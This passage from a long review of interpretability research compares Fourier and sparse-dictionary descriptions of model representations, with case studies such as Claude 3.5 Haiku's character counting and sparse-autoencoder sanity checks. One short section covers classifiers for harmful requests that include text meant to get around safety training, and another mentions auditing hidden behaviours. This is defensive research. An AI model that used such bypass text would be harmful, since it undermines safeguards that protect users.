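Feucht and colleagues did part of this experiment when they switched off Llama's two neurons with period 2. The model's answers shifted towards neighbouring months, which fits the Fourier account and is hard to explain with only a table of digit pairs. But Nikankin and colleagues' bag of heuristics also includes rules for odd and even numbers, and losing one of those rules could cause the same shift.

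To distinguish a Fourier circuit from a bag of independent rules, researchers would also need to check whether neurons with the same period work together. If the rules were independent, there would be no reason to expect the neurons' output vectors to add up to an angle. In Llama's layer 18 they roughly do, at least on the questions that Feucht and colleagues plotted, which favours the Fourier description for that layer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the change from 1995 to 1998 shows that a digit-pair feature has the predicted effect, but not whether the model stores that pair separately from the others.

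## What does a sparse dictionary make of a circle or a curve?

A Fourier description locates a point on a circle with two numbers, a cosine and a sine. A sparse dictionary can represent the same circle with many features, each active on only part of it. When a language model stores a quantity on a circle or a curve, both descriptions can be accurate, but one may make the computation much easier to follow.

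### Ten directions around a circle

Before looking for circles of weekdays and months in real models, Engels and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on points from a circle of radius 1. With only two features, the autoencoder used both for every point. Because activations can't be negative, two features can reconstruct only points in the wedge between their directions, so the autoencoder's constant term shifted the wedge to contain the whole circle. With ten features, the directions spread out around the circle, and each point activated only some of them.

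Suppose the ten directions are evenly spaced, 36 degrees apart, with direction j at angle θⱼ. For a point at angle θ, an encoder can then use

fⱼ = 2.08 × ReLU(cos(θ − θⱼ) − 0.698)

Each feature is active on an arc of about 91 degrees. A point exactly on one feature's direction activates that feature at 0.63 and its two neighbours at 0.23 each. A point halfway between two directions activates both at 0.53. In both cases, the weighted directions add up to the original point. Elsewhere, the reconstruction error is at most about 9% of the radius.

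Turning all ten directions by the same angle gives an equally good dictionary, because the circle has no starting point. Engels and colleagues therefore conclude that there is no natural choice of directions. The plane that contains the circle stays the same, but two training runs could produce different features within it, so the exact place where a feature peaks would mean nothing.

That plane can be recovered from the dictionary. In a second test, each data point came from one of two circles in perpendicular planes, and the autoencoder had 64 features. Almost every feature in use lay in one plane or the other. Engels and colleagues grouped similar features, as they later did for GPT-2 and Mistral, and recovered both circles almost exactly.

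The computation is harder to recover than the shape. If a dictionary uses ten features for each input, it may need a separate rule for each pair of features, so even the Clock algorithm could look like a lookup table.

### How many features does a circle need?

The sparsity penalty favours using more than ten directions. The activations for a point of length 1 must add up to at least 1, and their sum is closer to 1 when the point lies near one of the directions. The table shows the smallest average sum that allows perfect reconstruction with evenly spaced directions. A real encoder usually does slightly worse.

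| Directions | Angle between neighbours | Average total activation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 1.273 |
| 8 | 45° | 1.055 |
| 10 | 36° | 1.034 |
| 24 | 15° | 1.006 |

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 features on a circle and found this behaviour, which they call tiling. The loss kept falling slightly as the arcs got shorter, and levelled off only once there were dozens of features.

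They worry that a large dictionary might use its features to divide common curves ever more finely instead of learning rarer concepts. They simulated a dictionary with 100 million features and data in which the most common concept was a curve and all the others were simple directions. When the benefit of dividing the curve further fell off slowly enough, the dictionary learned only 3 million of the concepts.

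Michaud and colleagues do not know whether this happens in real models. In their experiments, tiling stopped early when the points varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle. A possible reason is that the encoder's threshold is fixed. With the encoder above, none of the ten features would be active at a radius of 0.5, and each would cover an arc of about 139 degrees at a radius of 2. Real circles may well vary in radius too, since the weekday circle that Engels and colleagues found in GPT-2 is closer to a cone, with a radius that depends on the strength of the representation.

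Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish two clean outcomes. A dictionary captures a curve if a small, fixed group of features reconstructs all of it, as the two-feature autoencoder does. It tiles the curve if different features cover different parts. On synthetic data with known curves, capture worked best when about four features were active at a time, which was also the setting that matched the data. When many more were active, there were redundant features at each point and individual features became less specific, which they call dilution.

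In practice, they find that autoencoders mix these solutions. Some parts of a curve get finer features than necessary, and others get several overlapping ones. A single feature can therefore be misleading, and steering with it can be unreliable. In the ten-direction example, suppose a researcher wants to move a point from 0 to 36 degrees and adds one unit of the feature at 36 degrees. The point moves only to 18 degrees, and its distance from the centre nearly doubles, to 1.9.

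### How Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed comparison of the two descriptions in a large language model. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width, such as old emails and source code. Tokens do not come with character counts, so the model has to compute the length of the current line, the usual line length and whether the next word fits.

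In one example from Gurnee and colleagues, lines can have up to 50 characters, and the current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. The next word should be "aluminum", but adding a space and that word would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model should start a new line. In a matching prompt about element 50, "tin" fits because it brings the line to 46 characters.

The researchers began with a 10-million-feature crosscoder, a sparse dictionary whose features are shared by several layers. They found ten features that respond to the number of characters so far in the line. For example, one is active at about 35 to 55 characters and another at about 45 to 65. The ranges get wider as the count increases. Usually two or three neighbouring features are active at once, as in the ten-direction example.

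They then averaged the residual stream after the early layers for each count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. The ten features reconstruct this curve well, apart from slight kinks near the feature directions.

A linear probe also predicted the count with an R² of 0.985. On its own, that result might have suggested that the model stores the count along a straight line.

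### Why the curve ripples

If the model placed counts along a straight line, it would need either a very long vector for a count of 150 or very little space between neighbouring counts. Giving each count its own dimension would use 150 dimensions. A curve that bends through a few dimensions is a compromise, since it keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable without very long vectors.

Ideally, each count's vector would resemble those of nearby counts and be perpendicular to all the others. Gurnee and colleagues study this on a circle, where the desired similarity depends only on the distance between two points. The best approximation in a few dimensions then keeps only the strongest Fourier waves. With five dimensions, these are a constant, a circle that turns once and a circle that turns twice. If all five dimensions have equal strength, the similarity between two points separated by an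 angle δ is

(1 + 2 cos δ + 2 cos 2δ) / 5

The similarity between two points' vectors is 1 when the points are identical and falls to 0 when they are 72 degrees apart. It reaches −0.25 at about 104 degrees, returns to 0 at 144 degrees and rises to 0.2 on the opposite side of the circle. These rises and falls, called ringing, appear as ripples in the curve. Haiku's count vectors show the same pattern. Vectors for somewhat distant counts point in partly opposite directions, and those for even more distant counts become similar again.

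Character counts don't wrap around, and the features' widening ranges break the symmetry of the circle. Even so, Fourier waves explain at most 10% less of the curve's variance than the same number of principal components, which explain the most variance possible for that number of directions. A Fourier description can therefore be a good approximation for a quantity that isn't periodic. The waves here come from fitting many ordered values into few dimensions, which could also happen with other quantities.

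### Comparing two counts with a rotation

To detect the end of a line, Haiku has to compare the current count with the width of earlier lines, which it represents at the newline tokens. Attention heads make this comparison. A head scores an earlier token by passing a vector from the current position (the query) and a vector from the earlier position (the key) through its weights, then multiplying the results.

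Gurnee and colleagues found heads whose weights twist the two curves so that a count lines up with a slightly larger line width. On a single circle, with the count i at angle wi and the width k at angle wk, such a head would compute

score = cos(w(k − i − ε))

where ε is the head's preferred number of remaining characters. The score is highest when the line is ε characters from its limit, whatever the limit is. If i and k were stored as plain numbers, the head could only multiply them, and the product would just keep growing with both.

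This score has the same form as the Clock's score for a candidate answer, cos(w(a+b−c)). Haiku compares two quantities by rotating one and measuring how well it matches the other, much as the small network compares a sum with each possible answer, although Haiku isn't doing modular addition. This requires a curve that the head's weights can slide as a whole along itself. A curve made of Fourier waves has that property, but not every rippled curve does.

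One head can't represent the number of characters remaining precisely enough, because its output would be similar for 5 and 17, so the model uses several heads with different offsets. The output of each lies almost along a line, but together they form a two-dimensional curve that separates all the relevant values. Several heads also build the original count together. The five main heads in the first layer predict it with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers raise this to 0.97.

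Near the end of the model, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, a boundary fitted to the average activations distinguished positions with a line break from those without one with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

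### Changing the count

To test whether the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues removed the curve's dimensions from one early layer. The loss rose considerably when the next token was a newline and hardly changed otherwise. In the aluminum prompt, they replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for other counts. This changed whether the model broke the line, even though they altered only the curve's six dimensions, in three early layers and at the last two tokens.

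They also used the mechanism to predict a mistake. Some of the counting heads normally attend to the previous newline, but in files that record changes to code, they attend to the marker "@@" instead. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt drew these heads' attention away from the newline and disrupted the model's prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive were mainly strings used in code or as separators. Strings that drew more attention away from the newline tended to disrupt the prediction more.

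These results are strong evidence that Haiku counts characters in this subspace. They do not favour the curve over the ten features, because both describe the same vectors and predict the same effect from replacing them. The twist is better evidence for the geometric description, because the researchers could see it in the attention heads' weights.

### Two descriptions of one object

Gurnee and colleagues call this relationship a duality. In one description, the count is a set of feature activations, and a boundary head uses many connections between count features and width features. In the other, the count is a position on a curve, and the head rotates the curve. They think both descriptions are true, but that the features split the computation into more pieces than necessary, which they call a "complexity tax".

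However, the researchers needed the features to find the curve. They had first tried to understand the task using only probes and patching, and made little progress because they didn't know which quantities to look for. For example, they had not thought to separate the current count from the line width, or expected the width to appear only at newlines. The geometric method also requires a quantity that can be measured and varied, so they had to rely on features for the parts of the task that depend on meaning, such as choosing "aluminum".

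The tiling is also less arbitrary than on the synthetic circle. Crosscoders of different sizes learned features with very similar ranges, perhaps because the start of a line gives the curve a fixed end. Gurnee and colleagues take this as evidence that the runaway tiling Michaud and colleagues worried about does not occur here. But they did find some splitting. Three features were active at about 20 to 45 characters but responded differently to the line width.

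### Line breaks in open models

In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) looked for the same curve in models with public weights. They wrapped 1,000 web documents into lines of up to 150 characters and measured how often each model predicted the line breaks.

| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best probe R² | Layer of best probe | Variance in top three components |
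|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12–20% (all sizes) | 0.363 | 6 | 78.8% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 | 97.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 | 95.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 | 93.9% |

The largest GPT-2 model has over a billion parameters but did far worse than Pythia-410m, so size alone doesn't determine this ability. Sinii and Balagansky suspect the training data matters more.

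The models that did well had smooth curves ordered by position, and so did Llama-3.1-8B. Dictionary features in Llama and Gemma-2-9B rose and fell at particular positions. For example, one feature in Llama peaked at about 62 characters. The directions of the selected features contained nearly the whole curve. Automatically generated labels often failed to describe what these features did.

The results differ from Haiku's in two main ways. The count was clearest in layers 3 to 6 in most models, and later in two Gemma models, whereas in Haiku it was clearest in the first two layers. Three dimensions were usually enough to describe the curve, compared with six in Haiku. The curve may be simpler partly because Sinii and Balagansky used a single line width, while the Haiku study used widths from 15 to 150.

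With a single line width, the number of characters so far also determines the number remaining, so probing can't establish which of the two a model represents. The curves in the better models turn about once every 155 positions, which is close to the line width and would fit either quantity. Sinii and Balagansky also did not change any activations. Their results show that similar representations are common in open models, but not that those models use the same boundary heads or algorithm.

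### When several features share a neuron

A dictionary description is simplest when features act independently. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measures how far this is true inside MLP neurons. The researchers used a crosscoder that reads activations aˡ from many layers l, computes one shared list of feature activations u, and reconstructs every layer from that list:

u = σ(Σₗ Eˡaˡ + b)

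âˡ = Dˡu

Here σ keeps only the strongest activations, and E and D are the encoder and decoder matrices. A neuron's input is then a constant plus one contribution from each active feature. Because of the ReLU, the neuron's output can differ from the sum of the outputs each feature would produce separately. If the constant is 0 and two features contribute 0.5 and −0.5, the output is 0, but the features acting separately would give 0.5 and 0.

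In TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small language model that writes children's stories, the largest contribution to a neuron made up an average of 30% of the total size of all contributions. Penalising all the other contributions during crosscoder training raised that share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error, and to 92% with a 25% increase. Pythia models from 14 million to one billion parameters showed very similar trade-offs.

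Individual new features also accounted for more of the computation. In the second layer, keeping only the largest contribution to each neuron preserved 63% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. With a penalty five times as strong, however, even the full reconstruction recovered only half as much of the model's performance as before.

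The researchers repeated the experiment on a one-layer transformer like the one that Nanda and colleagues explained. This time, the reconstruction error rose sharply once the largest contribution exceeded 60%. The reason they give is that each neuron in this network needs at least a sine and a cosine. A neuron that responds to one number a with phase φ computes

cos(wa + φ) = cos φ cos(wa) − sin φ sin(wa)

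If φ is −45 degrees and wa is 45 degrees, each term contributes 0.5 and the neuron's input is 1. If wa is −45 degrees instead, the cosine term still contributes 0.5, but the sine term contributes −0.5, so the input is 0. With the cosine term alone, the input would be 0.5 for both numbers.

A dictionary could avoid this interaction by tiling the circle, with one feature for each small range of angles. But the neurons also combine a with b, so for a single feature to determine the result, the dictionary would need a feature for each combination of the two, as in a lookup table.

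The modular addition network, the small network that researchers understand best, may therefore suit sparse dictionaries worse than a language model does. If so, dictionaries that describe modular addition badly could still work on ordinary text, and working on text would not show that they can describe a Fourier circuit well. This comparison is limited because TinyStories models have unusually interpretable neurons. The results are also averages over text, so a larger model could contain a few arithmetic neurons that behave like those in the modular addition network without noticeably changing the average.

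The same paper tries to turn crosscoders into compact proofs, which would guarantee a model's performance without running it on every input. Let εₗ be the largest possible difference between the model's activations and their reconstruction at layer l. Then

εₗ ≤ Kₗεₗ₋₁ + tₗ

where Kₗ is the most by which the layer can amplify an existing difference, and tₗ is the new error at that layer, including the error from interactions. The errors accumulate from layer to layer. The researchers get meaningful bounds within a single MLP layer, but the bounds for whole models are still vacuous, meaning that they guarantee nothing useful about performance. A complete proof would also have to cover attention and normalisation, for which the researchers have not yet worked out the bounds.

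## Do methods that succeed on small networks keep working on language models?

A method can work on language models even if the circuits it reveals in small networks do not appear in them. Researchers often develop methods on small networks because they already know what a good answer looks like there. But success on a small network is weak evidence that a method will work on language models if the small network satisfies an assumption that language models violate. Failure on a small network can also mislead. For example, crosscoders isolate the influences on a neuron less well in a modular addition network than in small language models.

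### The Local Interaction Basis

In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) describe a method that worked on small networks but not on language models. They assumed that a layer has no more features than dimensions, although the features need not line up with individual neurons. If that is true, a change of coordinates can separate the features without a larger dictionary.

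A common choice of coordinates is PCA, but activations can vary a great deal along a direction that does not affect anything later in the network. The Local Interaction Basis (LIB) corrects for this in two steps:

1. Centre the activations, drop the directions in which they hardly vary, and rescale the others to have equal variance.
2. For each input, compute the matrix J of derivatives of the next layer's features with respect to the current activations. Average JᵀJ over the inputs to get a matrix M. The eigenvectors of M are the new directions, and those with eigenvalues near zero are dropped.

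For a direction v of length 1, vᵀMv measures how strongly the next layer responds, on average, to a small movement along v. The eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues are therefore the directions that affect the next layer most. Bushnaq and colleagues start at the last layer and work backwards. They then estimate how strongly each feature influences each feature of the next layer, and delete as many of these connections as they can without harming the network's performance.

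On five networks trained on addition modulo 113, LIB did somewhat better than PCA. In the middle layers of the five networks, PCA kept a total of about 14 features that appeared irrelevant to the answer, while LIB kept three. LIB also needed fewer connections across the attention layer in every network, but across the MLP in only three of the five. Its features were not clearly closer to single waves than PCA's. In one hand-picked network, features with the same frequency mostly formed separate groups, but not reliably in the others.

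The results were better on small networks that sort images of animals and vehicles into ten categories. LIB needed fewer connections than PCA in every layer. It also found a single direction that separated animals from vehicles, while PCA spread this distinction over several directions. When Bushnaq and colleagues set the activation along LIB's direction to its average for the correct group, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%, which is good evidence that they had correctly identified what the direction does.

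They then applied LIB to GPT-2 small and to TinyStories-1M, a model with one million parameters. In GPT-2 small, a token's position in the text explained about 97% of the variance in the first four directions. Most of the other directions they looked at were hard to interpret, and no easier than those found by PCA. One was most active on "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card and on surnames beginning with H, but that description did not fit the texts on which it was moderately active.

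With either set of coordinates, 80% to 95% of the connections in GPT-2 small could be deleted before the loss rose by 0.1. LIB had only a slight and noisy advantage. Its advantage was more consistent in TinyStories-1M, for which the researchers had used more data. They did not think a similar gain in GPT-2 small would make the model much easier to understand.

Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that LIB failed on language models because these models have more features than dimensions, contrary to what they had assumed. The modular addition network could not have exposed this problem, because a network with five key frequencies needs only ten directions for them and the residual stream has 128 dimensions. LIB's failure is only weak evidence for superposition, though, because its advantage on modular addition was already modest.

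### Sparse dictionaries from synthetic data to Claude

Sparse dictionaries allow more features than dimensions, and researchers have applied them to much larger models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) traces their history from tests on synthetic data in 2022 to small transformers in 2023, where researchers found features for DNA sequences and legal terms. Researchers later trained dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. Ameisen and colleagues found the lookup-table features for addition in a transcoder with 30 million features, which they trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

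The method therefore runs on large models, but it may not describe them accurately. The table compares Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoders for two models. The reconstruction error is relative to the size of the MLP outputs and averaged over layers.

| | 18-layer research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the dictionary | 10 million | 30 million |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |
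| Active features per token | 88 | 235 |

Haiku's dictionary has three times as many features, but its error is nearly twice as large and it uses more features on each token. Larger dictionaries reduced the error in both models, so part of the gap may be because Haiku needs a larger one.

Errors in one layer also affect the next. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the missing part of each MLP output back in as an unexplained error term, so that the transcoder version's output matches the model's exactly. They then make the same small change in the model and the transcoder version and compare the effects. One layer later, the effects have a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction. The differences grow considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the effects, and larger dictionaries make the mismatch in size worse. A larger dictionary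 can therefore reconstruct activations better but predict the effects of an intervention less well.

Another gap is that the transcoder replaces only the MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues take the attention weights from the original model and do not explain them. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", their graph links the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally" but does not show why the model attended to that word. A graph with fixed attention weights would also omit part of the Clock algorithm for modular addition, because attention in Nanda and colleagues' network helps to multiply the two inputs through weights that depend on them.

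Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, whereas the description of the modular addition network covers every input. Their published examples come from that quarter, and even there they think they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The circuits they confirmed by intervening on Haiku itself are therefore a biased sample of what the model does, though the evidence for those circuits still holds.

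### Do dictionaries find the true features?

On synthetic data, researchers can compare a dictionary with the features that produced the activations. Korznikov and colleagues point out that earlier tests like this typically had only about twice as many features as dimensions, whereas dictionaries for language models often have at least 32 times as many. They generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time. They then trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder, each with the correct number of features and the correct target for how many should be active.

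When all features were equally common, three of the four autoencoders explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, recovered 3 out of 3,200. The fourth autoencoder, TopK, which allows exactly the same number of active features on every input, recovered 99.9% of the features.

In language models, some features are presumably much rarer than others. When Korznikov and colleagues varied the frequency of synthetic features, all four autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%. The autoencoders found almost only the most common features. The method can therefore fail even on synthetic data when the data are more realistic, and this failure can go unnoticed because reconstruction is still good.

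Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions that could learn less. They used activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, and made three baselines:

- The dictionary directions stay at their random starting values.
- The dictionary directions can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.
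- The encoder weights stay at their random starting values, which largely fixes the texts on which each feature is active.

| Measure | Ordinary autoencoders | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted changes to the model's answers | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The baselines do nearly as well on every measure, so a high score is poor evidence that a dictionary has found the model's own features. The baselines are not entirely random, though, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a large learned component (0.6). The experiment gives more reason to doubt the measures than to doubt sparse autoencoders.

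A 2025 study by Heap and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders with automatically generated labels seemed to work as well on randomly initialised models as on trained ones. *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, a partial defence of the method, takes this mainly as a sign that automatic labelling is still poor. It also notes that the study got better results on small neural networks, where the researchers knew which concepts were in the inputs. Small networks may therefore give too favourable an impression of the method.

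Dictionaries also vary between training runs. Korznikov and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose (2025), among others, as evidence that the learned features depend heavily on the random starting values. This is expected for features on a circle, where two runs could learn entirely different features that still describe the same circle. But researchers would recognise the shared circle only if they interpreted groups of features together, which they usually do not do with a list of millions.

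### Dictionaries against simpler methods

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a practical test of dictionary features on Gemma 2 9B. They reasoned that if the features match the concepts a model uses, a classifier built from a few of them should ignore accidental patterns in its training data and work well on new kinds of text. They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts to recognise harmful requests, including requests with added text meant to get around the model's safety training. They then tested the classifiers on prompts from other sources, with other methods of getting around that training.

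A linear probe on the model's activations was nearly perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. A single dictionary feature could not fit the training data. About 20 features together did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the dictionary further on conversations closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the dictionary's reconstruction of the activations. These probes were again significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts, which suggests the dictionary had discarded relevant information. The model may also have no single concept of harmful intent, and the linear probe may have combined many concepts. In that case, the dictionary could be correct and still be a poor tool for this task.

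A dictionary helped researchers notice misleading differences in format between the harmful and harmless training prompts, such as whether a prompt ended in brackets. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods without a dictionary could spot such patterns about as well.

Methods other than sparse dictionaries also have problems with unfamiliar inputs. Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained transformers on tasks such as matching brackets, then simplified their internal representations by clustering them or keeping only a few dimensions. The simplified versions matched the originals less closely on inputs with new kinds of structure than on inputs like the training data. Researchers can rule out this problem for modular addition, where they can check every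 input, but not for a language model.

After their results, Smith and colleagues gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority, but they still consider them useful for exploring unexplained behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues used a dictionary this way on Haiku. Its features led them to the curve that represents the character count, which they then confirmed with other experiments. For this purpose, a dictionary does not need to contain the true features, as long as it suggests hypotheses that researchers can test on the model.

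The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both since turned away from trying to explain models completely. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes the Google DeepMind team's move from ambitious reverse engineering to work that it can validate on current models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar shift at Anthropic towards monitoring models and investigating unwanted behaviour. Lindsey's reasons are mostly about the urgency of safety work, so Anthropic's shift is only weak evidence that a full decomposition is impossible.

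### Decomposing weights instead of activations

Parameter decomposition splits up a network's weights instead of its activations. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) requires that the parts add up to the original weights, that as few as possible be necessary on any one input, and that each be simple. Researchers first tested such methods on toy models whose mechanisms they knew. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) then applied a new version to an entire four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

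They write each weight matrix as

W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

where each part c responds to the input's component along v_c and writes in the direction u_c, and Δ is a small remainder. On each token, a second network gives every part an importance g between 0 and 1. Braun and colleagues then multiply each part by a factor m anywhere between g and 1. The model's predictions should stay nearly the same for every permitted choice of factors, including choices that an optimiser makes to cause as much damage as possible.

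This requirement is meant to prevent the decomposition from splitting one mechanism into many. Suppose a matrix copies a point on a circle, and ten parts each copy the component along one of ten evenly spaced directions. For a point exactly on one of the directions, that part alone gives the right output. Switching on the other nine should leave the output unchanged, but it makes the output five times too long. Two perpendicular parts, one for each coordinate, avoid this problem. In principle, parameter decomposition should therefore favour a description of a circle much like the Fourier one, whereas a sparse dictionary tends to tile it.

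The experiments support the claim about splitting. Braun and colleagues varied the number of available parts from half to four times the number in their main run, and the number in use hardly changed, whereas transcoder features kept splitting as the transcoders got larger.

The main decomposition has 38,912 parts, of which 9,972 are in use and an average of 205 are important on each token. The next table shows how well the model predicts text with different parts switched on. The last column gives the share of the original training computation that the model had used when it had the same loss.

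| Parts switched on | Loss | Training computation recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random permitted factors | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last column is a harsh measure because the loss falls slowly late in training, so a difference of only 0.01 is equivalent to losing 17.6% of the computation. On the same measure, replacing one layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder of 16 million features recovered about 10%. This comparison favours parameter decomposition because GPT-4 is a much larger model, but Braun and colleagues replaced the weights of all four layers, while the autoencoder replaced the activations of only one.

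The decomposition holds up less well against deliberate attempts to break it. The KL divergence between its predictions and the original model's, which is 0 when they are identical, was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful factors and 25.3 after 160 steps. Parts that the method marks as unimportant can therefore still greatly distort the predictions in some combinations. Braun and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable, but they do not claim to have found the model's exact mechanisms.

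With standard training, parameter decomposition gave lower loss than transcoders for the same number of active parts. When Braun and colleagues trained both on the same objectives, parameter decomposition no longer had a general advantage, although the transcoders were more closely fitted to whichever objective they were trained on.

A clearer advantage is that the method also decomposes attention. It found parts that were active on related words, such as forms of "to be" or conjunctions. Most of the parts that determine attention weights were spread over several heads, so an analysis of one head at a time would miss such computations. The researchers add that testing harmful combinations seemed important for identifying the right parts of a circuit, and they see this as a reason to doubt some circuits found without such tests.

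Parameter decomposition has therefore produced interpretable parts for a language model, which LIB failed to do. But that model has only about half as many parameters as GPT-2 small, and less than a hundredth as many as Llama-3.1-8B. It is too early to say whether the method will work on the models in which researchers have found Fourier features.

### The return to single neurons

Single neurons looked less interpretable in early small language models than they do in large recent ones. Cammarata recalls that in a 2023 study of a one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. In another study that year, about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure. Partly because of these results, researchers concluded that they needed dictionaries.

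Cammarata's much higher estimate for Qwen3-32B, about 90%, is not directly comparable because both the tools and the definition of a function changed. Evidence from image models suggests that architecture also matters. In the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier, almost no neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata found that 99% to 100% were after improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. If architecture does matter, researchers may have mistaken a defect of some early networks for a general property of neural networks.

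Tigges and colleagues tested descriptions of neurons by using them to make predictions. Given a description, a second model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. For strong activations, it could also simulate the neuron well enough to repair 73% of the repairable damage from switching it off. These are better tests than asking whether a description sounds plausible. But they mainly concern strong activations, and knowing when each neuron fires is not enough to explain how thousands of them produce an answer.

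The number of neurons may be the larger obstacle. Tigges and colleagues needed only 7.8% of the neurons in the blocks selected for each token, but inneratom-ai points out that this leaves aside a block that is active on every token. Counting its neurons too, the model keeps about 18%. With the same limit on the loss, a rise of 2.9%, other models need the following numbers of neurons:

| Model family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
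|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

By comparison, the transcoder for Haiku uses 235 features per token, but it reproduces the model much less accurately. Describing a single task can take far fewer components. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, 28 neurons account for most of that layer's contribution to addition.

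Researchers disagree about whether neurons or dictionaries give the better trade-off. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders substantially outperformed neurons on reconstruction, sparsity and interpretability, whereas Arora and colleagues found that neurons were as sparse as sparse autoencoder features. To choose neurons, Ameisen and colleagues removed every activation below a threshold, while Arora and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each neuron affects the output. A weakly active neuron can have a large effect, so a threshold on activation may make neurons look worse than they are.

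Parameter decomposition gives some independent support for describing MLPs in terms of neurons. Linsefors notes that Braun and colleagues' method found fewer MLP parts in use than the model has MLP neurons. If the MLPs contained many more mechanisms than neurons, the method should have found more parts. This evidence comes from one small model and assumes the method found all the mechanisms.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes it easier to follow a computation through a model. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the name "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in unrelated text about who wrote the Gospel of John. Making a model forget a fact usually required changing many neurons, although most of them represented related concepts.

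*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used single neurons to detect harmful text, in a practical test similar to Google DeepMind's. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They could also steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received further training.

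## Is there reason to expect the descriptions to carry over beyond arithmetic?

Most of the evidence for Fourier descriptions comes from work on numbers, which waves can represent unusually well because adding 1 always corresponds to the same rotation. To judge whether the descriptions could hold more widely, we need to know which other parts of language have this regularity, and whether any circuits found in small networks have also been found in large models.

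### Which parts of language have a symmetry?

Karkada and colleagues traced the circle of months to a symmetry in text, where the interval between two months largely determines how often they appear together. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend this argument to other symmetries. Let M(x, y) measure how much more often the words x and y appear near each other than chance would predict. Suppose that a change g turns each word in a family into another, as "three months later" does. It is a symmetry of the text if, for every pair,

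M(gx, gy) = M(x, y)

Storan and colleagues prove that in models like word2vec, the symmetries determine which shapes the embeddings can have, while the text determines the size of each shape.

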